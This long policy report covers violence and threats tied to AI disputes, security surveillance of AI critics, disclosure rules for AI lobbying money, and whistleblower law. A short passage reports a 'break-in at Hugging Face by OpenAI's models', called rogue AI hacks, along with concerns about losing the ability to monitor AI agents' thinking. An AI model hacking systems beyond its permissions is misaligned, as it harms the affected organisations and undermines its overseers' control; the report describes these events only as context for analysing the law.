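Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative, which tracks political violence, keeps the best running count of threats against local officials. Its national list includes more than 2,000 incidents of threats and harassment so far, and it separately surveys local elected officials twice a year. Hiller (2026), presenting the initiative's results, described hostility as persistently high since 2022. According to Princeton SPIA (2026), the initiative's annual report found that threats against officials spiked in 2025.

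Bridging Divides Initiative's *Threats and Harassment Dataset* (2026) records only 15 incidents for March 2026, fewer than in February. The researchers added more than 30 incidents in the same update, so earlier months' totals can rise as they learn of more cases. The dataset probably misses many threats that officials never made public. Most of the March incidents had an unknown or unclassified motive, so a threat over an AI bill could be in the dataset without being identified as one.

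Disputes over AI account for a small part of this. In several years of the Princeton data, The Verge found only a handful of notable cases involving data centers. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, where a company was building a contested data center, resigned in May 2026 and cited death threats. The Capitol Police said in an intelligence note on data centers that they were not investigating any threats to members of Congress motivated by the centers, according to *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*.

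The Soufan Center searched X and Reddit for a year, up to July 2026, for posts about data centers. It found hundreds with threatening language, a small fraction of all the hostile posts. Most direct threats were against buildings and equipment. A small minority named council members or planning commissions, and many of the rest had no specific target ("everyone involved").

These numbers may nevertheless understate the danger to local officials. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, argued in a journal published at West Point that as executives improve their security, attackers will turn to people who have none. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) describes this shift as already under way. The timing of the April attacks doesn't fit, since the shots at Gibson's house came before the attack on Altman's. The reasoning is still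 sensible, because a councilman who votes for a data center is much easier to reach than the head of the company that will use it.

### Whether warnings about AI incite violence

Three days after the firebombing, San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, urged the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In a blog post, Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker had played a role in the attack. He also wrote that the public's fear and anxiety about AI "is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Others blame the safety movement. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made that argument months before the firebombing, after police began searching for an activist from the protest group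 Stop AI over alleged death threats that had closed an OpenAI office.

Moreno-Gama's writings give the claim some support. When police arrested him, he was carrying a document about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to Fortune (2026). It also listed the names and addresses of AI executives. Local News Matters reports that in the document he allegedly admitted trying to kill Altman, asked others to join him, and closed with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama had belonged to a group that wants to pause AI development and had posted regularly on its chat server. According to the Soufan Center, his posts moved from an interest in AI safety to a fear of extinction and finally to endorsing martyrdom.

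So he probably got his belief about extinction from people who warn about it, but the belief that one should respond by killing an executive may have come from somewhere else. The Week's *AI* notes that he had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer in 2024. That killing had nothing to do with AI. If Ward is right about the psychosis, it is even harder to say how much any argument influenced him.

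Extinction warnings also explain at most one of the two April attacks, because whoever shot at Gibson's house objected to data centers, which people mostly oppose over electricity bills, water and noise. AI executives have given such warnings too. Altman himself wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement on extinction risk along with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls. This doesn't refute Jenkins, who named nobody, but it makes it odd to hold advocates responsible for an idea that Altman, the victim of the other attack, helped to spread.

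The legal definition of "incitement" is much narrower. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), American governments can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A forecast that AI may kill everyone by 2035 clearly fails this test. Moreno-Gama's alleged appeal for others to continue his work comes closer to meeting it, but even that might not meet the imminence requirement.

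The moral question is harder, because a warning can be accurate and still push an unstable listener toward violence. Anyone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone can hardly be expected to keep quiet about it, but she can choose how to say it. She can say plainly that attacking people is wrong. She can also avoid remarks like the podcaster John Sherman's about people burning down AI companies' buildings. (Some of the worst material may not be sincere at all: the "Jonathan Doomer" account that posted a picture of an assault rifle appears to have been a fake.)

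Advocacy groups denounced the attack on Altman, and the group that Moreno-Gama had joined distanced itself from him. Stop AI had gone further in late 2025, when it publicly warned that one of its own activists might be a danger to himself or others and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. It said it did not know of a specific threat. The warning was embarrassing for a small protest group, so it is better evidence that the group opposes violence than a press release issued after an attack. The Soufan Center found some online messages praising Altman's attacker, though far fewer than Mangione received.

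### When security becomes surveillance

Police and companies have good reason to look for potential attackers, but some have also been watching people who have only complained.

In December 2025 a fusion center in Philadelphia, an office where local, state and federal police share intelligence, issued a bulletin about extremists and data centers. The Intercept obtained the bulletin and reported on it in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026). The analysts acknowledged that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area, but they listed signs of a growing threat, including "disruptive First Amendment activity", calls for boycotts, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Their evidence included a Facebook meme and a blog post that borrowed its call for a "Butlerian Jihad" from the *Dune* novels.

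Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, called the bulletin "a very dangerous attempt" to make protected speech look sinister. Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesman, replied that the center respects lawful advocacy and that its assessments are meant to provide "situational awareness", not to treat protected speech as a crime.

The analysts deserve some credit for predicting violence over data centers four months before someone shot at Gibson's house, but their list of signs would not have helped find the shooter. Seven in ten Americans oppose having a data center built near them, so a sign such as complaining about electricity bills would fit most of the population. Gripp's reply doesn't address this. The objection is that the center told police across the country to treat boycotts as a sign of danger, not that it called them a crime.

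Daniel Boguslaw made the complaint about Anthropic in The American Prospect in the fall of 2026. He found a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, paid up to $230,000 a year, to investigate "terrorism, crime, activism" and other threats. He also found a podcast in which Anthropic's security managers described their work. Samdesk, a monitoring service, once alerted them that a protest had been moved forward, and they used the hour's notice to take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. One manager said he wanted security to become "predictive and preventative".

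Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. The phrase is his, not the company's, but Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* repeats it in a way that could leave readers unsure whose it is. Anthropic did not answer Boguslaw's request for comment. It had told the Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to notice escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

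Steering an executive around a demonstration does the demonstrators little harm, and any company would probably have done it in the week after the firebombing. The job advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism alongside terrorism. Whether that matters in practice depends on who is in the person-of-interest files and why, which Anthropic has not disclosed. There is no evidence that the files include legislators or people who campaign for AI safety bills.

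In one case, a user told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had the chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic called the San Francisco police but refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking, and he was never charged. A named target and a claimed weapon were surely enough to justify the call. Withholding the messages is harder to defend, because the police had to judge how serious he was from Anthropic's summary. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, had some sympathy for the company, which could face liability if it kept quiet and someone died. But he warned that as AI companies become "more hated", they will feel pressure to report people who pose no danger.

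### Safeguards

Threatening to kill a legislator is already a crime if the sender was at least reckless about whether the message would be taken as a threat, so the main gap is in enforcement. Representative Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, said the Justice Department had declined to prosecute several death threats against him and his family. After he complained publicly, Attorney General Pam Bondi phoned to ask which cases he meant, according to NOTUS's *House Democrats Doubt the Trump Administration Takes Threats Against Them Seriously*. Prosecutors may have had sound reasons for declining, but an official who is told only that the government won't act can't tell whether they did.

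A large AI company can afford security guards and analysts, while a township treasurer probably has neither. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute, urged the Federal Election Commission to replace its case-by-case rulings with clear rules on when candidates may spend campaign funds on security. The commission adopted a rule later in 2024. It helps federal candidates and officeholders, but state legislators, who have written most of the AI safety laws, depend on their own states' rules. Lawfare has proposed that governments and private donors share the security costs of public servants at every level.

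Lawfare also recommends stronger data privacy laws. Both April attacks took place at the victim's home, and Moreno-Gama allegedly had a list of other executives' addresses. Finding a home address takes little skill. A reporter for The Indiana Lawyer, for example, confirmed the location of the shooting by matching it to Gibson's address in public records. A law could let officials remove their addresses from such records and from the websites that sell them. It would need exceptions, because voters and journalists sometimes have to check whether a councilman lives in his district.

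Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, wants police to keep "a narrow focus on indicators of violent intent" while politicians respond to the public's complaints about AI. She doesn't want the government to treat the whole backlash as a national security problem. Based on the known cases, such indicators could be a specific target, an attempt to find out where that person lives or works, and a step such as buying a weapon or traveling. The Claude user showed two of these by his own account, while the critics of utility bills in Philadelphia showed none.

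A narrow standard would miss some attackers. Before April 10, much of what Moreno-Gama posted probably looked like many other people's angry posts, and the Soufan Center found that most talk of "Luigi-ing" someone is not credible. Police who followed Abrams's advice might not have noticed Moreno-Gama until he had a list of addresses and a ticket to San Francisco. But the broader standard would also have covered millions of people who dislike data centers, so it probably would not have found him any sooner.

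## Disclosure rules, false-statement laws and whistleblower protection

Under American law, threatening to kill a legislator is a crime, but lying about her bill or paying someone else to spread the lie usually isn't. The law mostly leaves voters to judge political claims for themselves and focuses on requiring disclosure of who is behind them. Those disclosure rules mainly cover elections, so they miss much of what happens in a fight over a bill.

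### Why lying about a bill is usually legal

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water board, falsely told a meeting that he had won the Medal of Honor. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made that lie a crime, but the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Four justices, led by Anthony Kennedy, rejected the government's argument that false statements have no First Amendment protection. They noted that the lies the law may punish, such as fraud, perjury and defamation, usually do some further harm, and they suggested that the government could publish a list of real medal winners instead. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan would have allowed somewhat more regulation of lies, but Breyer thought that punishing political lies was especially risky.

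Appeals courts then struck down state laws against election lies. In 2010 the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, planned a billboard accusing Steven Driehaus, an Ohio congressman, of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion by voting for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus denied that the act funded abortion and complained to the commission that enforced Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. The billboard company refused to run the ad. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the group could challenge the ban, and two years later the Sixth Circuit struck it down. In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to lie knowingly or recklessly about a ballot question. Anyone could file a complaint, and the judges worried that campaigns would use complaints to tie up their opponents before a vote.

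The Ohio dispute, like those over California's SB 1047, was about what a law would do. A ban on misdescribing AI bills would very likely fail in court for similar reasons, and it could also be used against the bills' sponsors. Y Combinator falsely claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. If someone had filed a complaint about that claim, Andreessen Horowitz could have filed one about Scott Wiener's statement that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe, which was also wrong. An official would then have had to decide during the legislative session whether either side had lied.

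Federal law punishes lies to Congress in committee investigations and in documents that the law requires, such as lobbying reports, but not in an ordinary meeting with a senator's staff. California goes further in Section 86205 of its Government Code, which forbids lobbyists from deceiving officials about a material fact concerning a bill, creating "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor", or sending officials messages in the name of an invented person. This is close to a ban on astroturfing, but it covers only lobbyists and lobbying firms, which usually excludes a public relations firm that never contacts officials.

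SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, or about how they manage that risk. A company could therefore face a penalty for lying to the public about a failed safety test, but not for lying about what the next safety bill would do.

Using real people's names without their consent is also risky. Three marketing companies agreed to pay New York more than $4 million over the fake comments on net neutrality. If the commenter is invented, such as a fictional nurse's aide, there is no impersonated person to complain.

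### The railroads and the truckers

Companies used front groups in legislative fights long before the internet. Around 1950, a group of eastern railroads that were losing freight to trucks hired a publicity firm, Carl Byoir & Associates, to campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The firm disguised much of its material as the work of independent citizens and civic groups. The truckers blamed the campaign for the Pennsylvania governor's veto of a bill that would have let trucks carry heavier loads. They sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, and won at trial.

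The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the judgment in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the Sherman Act governs business competition, not political activity such as asking the government for a law, even when the aim is to ruin a competitor. He disapproved of the deception but thought it was irrelevant under the act. The justices left an exception for "sham" lobbying, which later cases limited mostly to companies that use a government procedure itself to harass a competitor and don't care about the result.

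Under *Noerr*, an AI company that secretly paid for a fake news site to defeat a bill would probably be safe from an antitrust suit by a competitor that supported the bill. But the ruling doesn't give the company a right to secrecy. In 1954 the Supreme Court had upheld a federal law that made lobbyists register and report their spending, although it read the law to cover only direct contact with members of Congress. Federal lobbying registers still leave out appeals to the public, which made up most of the work of Byoir, the publicity firm in *Noerr*.

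### Where the AI networks' money comes from and goes

A super PAC must report each donor who gives more than $200 in a year and everyone it pays more than $200, with dates, amounts and the purpose of each payment. A 501(c)(4) group has to report ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate, but it generally doesn't have to name its donors unless they gave for that purpose. If its ads attack a bill without mentioning a candidate, it usually reports nothing to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

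The main network supporting AI safety rules benefits from this gap. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, gave $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $7.9 million to its Republican counterpart, according to Koltai. The super PACs' filings name Public First Action as the donor, so voters can't learn from them who supplied the money. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but it didn't have to. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, also benefits from the gap.

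In May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), which wants tighter rules on political money, filed an FEC complaint about payments by Think Big and American Mission, the Democratic and Republican arms of Leading the Future's network. Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid about 94 percent of its spending to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used addresses at mailbox services in Nevada. Neither had a website or any known customer outside the network. Yet Think Big reported in its filings that Lantern provided polling, research, television ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting.

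By late October, the amount received had grown to $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny, which takes the figures from Sledge's analysis.

Paying through a company is often legal. In 1983 the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it needn't list everyone its media firm paid, because the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions, so the super PACs must name the firms that did the work.

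There are some good precedents for requiring a committee to name the final recipient of money it pays through another company. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in Louisiana in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank company through his media firm because he didn't want voters to connect him with the company, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. The Federal Election Commission treated this as a knowing violation. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. In a lawsuit over that dismissal, Campaign Legal Center (2022) alleged that the campaign had put more than $750 million through two firms affiliated with it. The three commissioners thought a committee had to name the final recipient only if the company in between was a mere conduit. Lantern and Summit Ridge might be conduits even by that standard, but the public record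 doesn't show whether they have staff or do any work.

Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The arrangement may also have a less sinister explanation than hiding a crime. Campaign Legal Center itself suggests in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the consultants may have wanted to avoid criticism for opposing AI regulation, or pressure from politicians who expect them to work for only one party.

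Leading the Future admitted that a vendor had apparently used The Wire by Acutus, the fake news site, but didn't name the vendor. Full payment records, with the missing names included, might let outsiders narrow the list. Nothing shows that this vendor was paid through Lantern or Summit Ridge, but nobody can check while the filings trace payments only as far as two mailboxes.

### A regulator that cannot act

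The FEC can't act on the complaint for now because it needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a fine, and only two of its six seats are filled. It has had fewer than four members since May 2025. Its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026). Staff members still publish reports and accept complaints. But about a week before the midterms, an attempted hack took the electronic filing system offline and delayed reports of last-minute spending, according to Nossaman's *Compliance Notes* (2026).

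Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate hadn't held a hearing on either by early October. Confirming them would restore a quorum with two members from each party, and every enforcement decision would then have to be unanimous. Even in its last year with a quorum, the FEC closed 180 cases and collected only about $1 million in total, less than 3 percent of what went through the two Delaware companies.

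A future commission could still pursue the super PACs over payments made since December 2025, because the government has five years to seek civil penalties in court. That deadline is near for 95 older cases, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*.

A group that files a complaint can sue the FEC for failing to act on it. If the FEC then ignores a court order, the group can sue the alleged violator directly. Without a quorum, the commission can't authorize its lawyers to defend it against a suit over its failure to act, as Mondaq's *Federal Election Commission Loses Quorum* explains. This could make a private lawsuit easier, but the law is unsettled. The federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments in February 2025 on whether courts may review the commission's decisions not to enforce the law. It still hadn't ruled in July 2026, when The Volokh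 Conspiracy's *What Happened to End Citizens United PAC v. FEC?* criticized the delay.

### One influencer post about a bill

Suppose the California Senate is about to vote on an AI safety bill. A 501(c)(4) group pays a Los Angeles fitness influencer $5,000 for a TikTok video in which she says, "This bill lets the state delete your favorite apps. Call your senator and say no." The claim is false, but she believes it, and she doesn't disclose the payment.

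| Rule | Does it reach the video? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against false statements | No | She isn't defaming anyone, committing fraud or testifying under oath |
| FEC reports and ad labels | No | She doesn't mention a candidate |
| Federal Trade Commission's endorsement rules | Probably not | They make influencers disclose payment for promoting products, and a bill isn't a product |
| California's law on paid political posts | No | It covers candidates and ballot measures |
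| California's bot law | No | She is a person |
| California's lobbying reports | Yes, for the group | Spending $5,000 in a quarter to get people to contact legislators triggers a report |
| TikTok's own rules | Yes | TikTok bans paid political posts, including those by creators |

California's lobbying report would come too late for most viewers because the group files it after the quarter ends, and the video would carry no label. If the influencer said the bill was terrible but didn't ask anyone to call, the group might not have to report the payment. TikTok would also have to notice that someone had paid her before it could act.

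Different rules would apply if the facts changed slightly. If the bill were in Congress, the California report would not be required, and there would be no equivalent entry in the federal register. If a super PAC paid her to tell viewers to vote against the bill's sponsor in a congressional race, the PAC would have to report the payment, possibly under the name of a company like Lantern. She probably still wouldn't have to label the video. The FEC updated its rules for online ads in 2022 but never made clear what they require of influencers posting on their own accounts. In races for state office, California has since 2024 required people who are paid to post to name the committee that paid them.

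A bot could deliver the same message legally. California's law forbids using an automated account to deceive people about whether it is human in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election, but it doesn't mention pressure on legislators. It also defines "online" as public websites and apps, so it probably wouldn't apply to the emails from "Michael Chen", the software that posed as a reporter for Acutus.

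The European Union's regulation on political advertising would cover the video if it were about a European bill. The regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, includes paid messages designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process" as well as an election. The influencer's post would need a label naming the sponsor and a notice giving the amount paid and the source of the money. Unpaid personal opinions are exempt. The law also limits how advertisers use personal data to target people, and fines can reach 6 percent of annual turnover.

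Meta and Google responded to the EU's political advertising rules by refusing to carry political ads there. They called the rules unworkable, though both could surely have afforded to comply. Their refusal hurts small campaigns that used to buy €200 of Facebook ads more than large companies, which can still hire lobbyists and publicists.

### What whistleblower laws protect

Payment records rarely show what a sponsor knew, so an insider may be the only source of that information. SB 53 protects some employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that her report contributed to it.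 The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer in another department who found a falsified safety report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct but is much less help if the conduct is dangerous and legal.

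SB 53 didn't cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. To claim the law's whistleblower protection, an employee who had reported the break-in to the attorney general before OpenAI did would have needed to argue that it pointed to a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

New York's RAISE Act has no comparable whistleblower section, so workers there rely on the state's general law, which is broader than SB 53 in some ways. It covers former employees and contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no law has been broken.

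Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025. The bill would give national protection to employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. They could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to court. Employers couldn't use confidentiality agreements to make them give up these rights. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

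These laws generally don't protect someone who goes to the press. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to promise not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

Whistleblower laws also don't cover deception about bills well. If an employee found a memo showing that her company didn't believe its own warnings about a safety bill, she would have trouble claiming protection for revealing it, because misdescribing a bill to the public is generally legal and isn't a danger to public health. She would have a stronger claim if the memo showed that the company had filed a false lobbying report.

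### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the week before. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on the app Signal with the outside researcher. OpenAI fired all three a week later.

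Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints a statement in which OpenAI accuses the researchers of breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also mentions a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published", but doesn't describe it. The company says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

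The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. In their joint letter, the three say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

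The public evidence doesn't settle this. Disappearing messages are consistent with a leak, but many people in technology use them routinely. OpenAI was not alone in worrying about leaks of model designs. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems that fall, it also kept model architectures off limits because they might leak. That supports OpenAI's policy but doesn't show that the three broke it. The lack of a written explanation counts against OpenAI, although employers often say little because they fear a lawsuit.

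SB 53 would give the researchers only limited protection. Korbak and Balesni probably count as employees responsible for managing safety risks, and the law could protect warnings they gave to managers. But they would have to show that the warnings concerned a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. A fear that future models will be harder to monitor may be too general. The law is less likely to protect their messages to METR, a private nonprofit that is not on its list of recipients. The federal bill has the same limitation. Their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees can't have caused the dismissals because they wrote it afterward.

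If the fired employees got past those hurdles, they would need to show that protected warnings contributed to their dismissals. OpenAI would then need strong evidence that it would have fired them over the leak alone, and could no longer rely on an unspecified breach of trust. If it had that evidence, OpenAI would win, as it should, because a whistleblower law doesn't excuse unrelated misconduct.

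The letter asks OpenAI for a simpler remedy, a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organizations, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Clear rules would protect secrets as well as researchers. They would also limit the chilling effect. Whoever is right about the firings, an employee who can't tell what the three researchers did wrong may stop talking to METR altogether.

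### Reforms and what they would cost

The easiest reform would be to label paid posts about bills. A state could require people to disclose the payment and name the sponsor when they take more than, say, $500 to post about pending legislation. This rule would have covered many of the influencers who appear to have promoted chip sales without a label, but it would not apply to unpaid people who post under false names. The Supreme Court protected such speakers in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), after Margaret McIntyre handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. Paid posts are different enough that a labeling rule would have a decent chance in court, though a judge might object to a low threshold.

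Requiring groups that campaign on bills to disclose their donors is much harder to defend. A public register would reveal who pays for Build American AI, but it would also have given OpenAI the list of funders that Encode refused to hand over when OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep them confidential. The Court has been more willing to allow disclosure requirements in elections, which it upheld by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*.

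A high threshold would reduce the harm. A register that named only donors of $100,000 or more to groups spending over $1 million a year on a state's legislation would spare small donors and small watchdogs like The Midas Project. Large donors to unpopular causes would still face harassment. Some money would also move to groups spending just under $1 million, but splitting $10 million among enough groups to keep each below the threshold would be a lot of work.

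Legislators could extend whistleblower protection to disclosures made to independent safety evaluators. They would need an exception for narrowly defined trade secrets, or companies might give evaluators less access. Hindustan Times reports that, according to METR, OpenAI has already redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot that placed outside researchers inside the company.

### What needs no new law

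Justice Kennedy's idea of a public list of medal winners works quite well for bills. A sponsor can publish the current text beside a dated list of common claims, each with the clause that supports or contradicts it, and update the list after every amendment. Wiener tried something similar with SB 1047, but only after the claim about jail had spread, and his letter contained errors. Linking every correction to a numbered version of the bill would have caught some of those errors. A nonpartisan legislative office would be more credible than a sponsor, though it might be slow.

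Platforms can add information about accounts that no statute requires. X's warnings about unreliable account locations helped expose the sockpuppets that defended Nvidia. Such warnings don't force users to reveal their names, but they can mislead readers about real users who hide their connections for safety.

Watchdogs can also make the existing records easier to use. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, has built AI Money Watch, a site that uses FEC filings to track Leading the Future's spending, according to Common Dreams. Voters can use it to see which candidates benefited, but not who made the ads, because for most of that money the filings list only Lantern and Summit Ridge.
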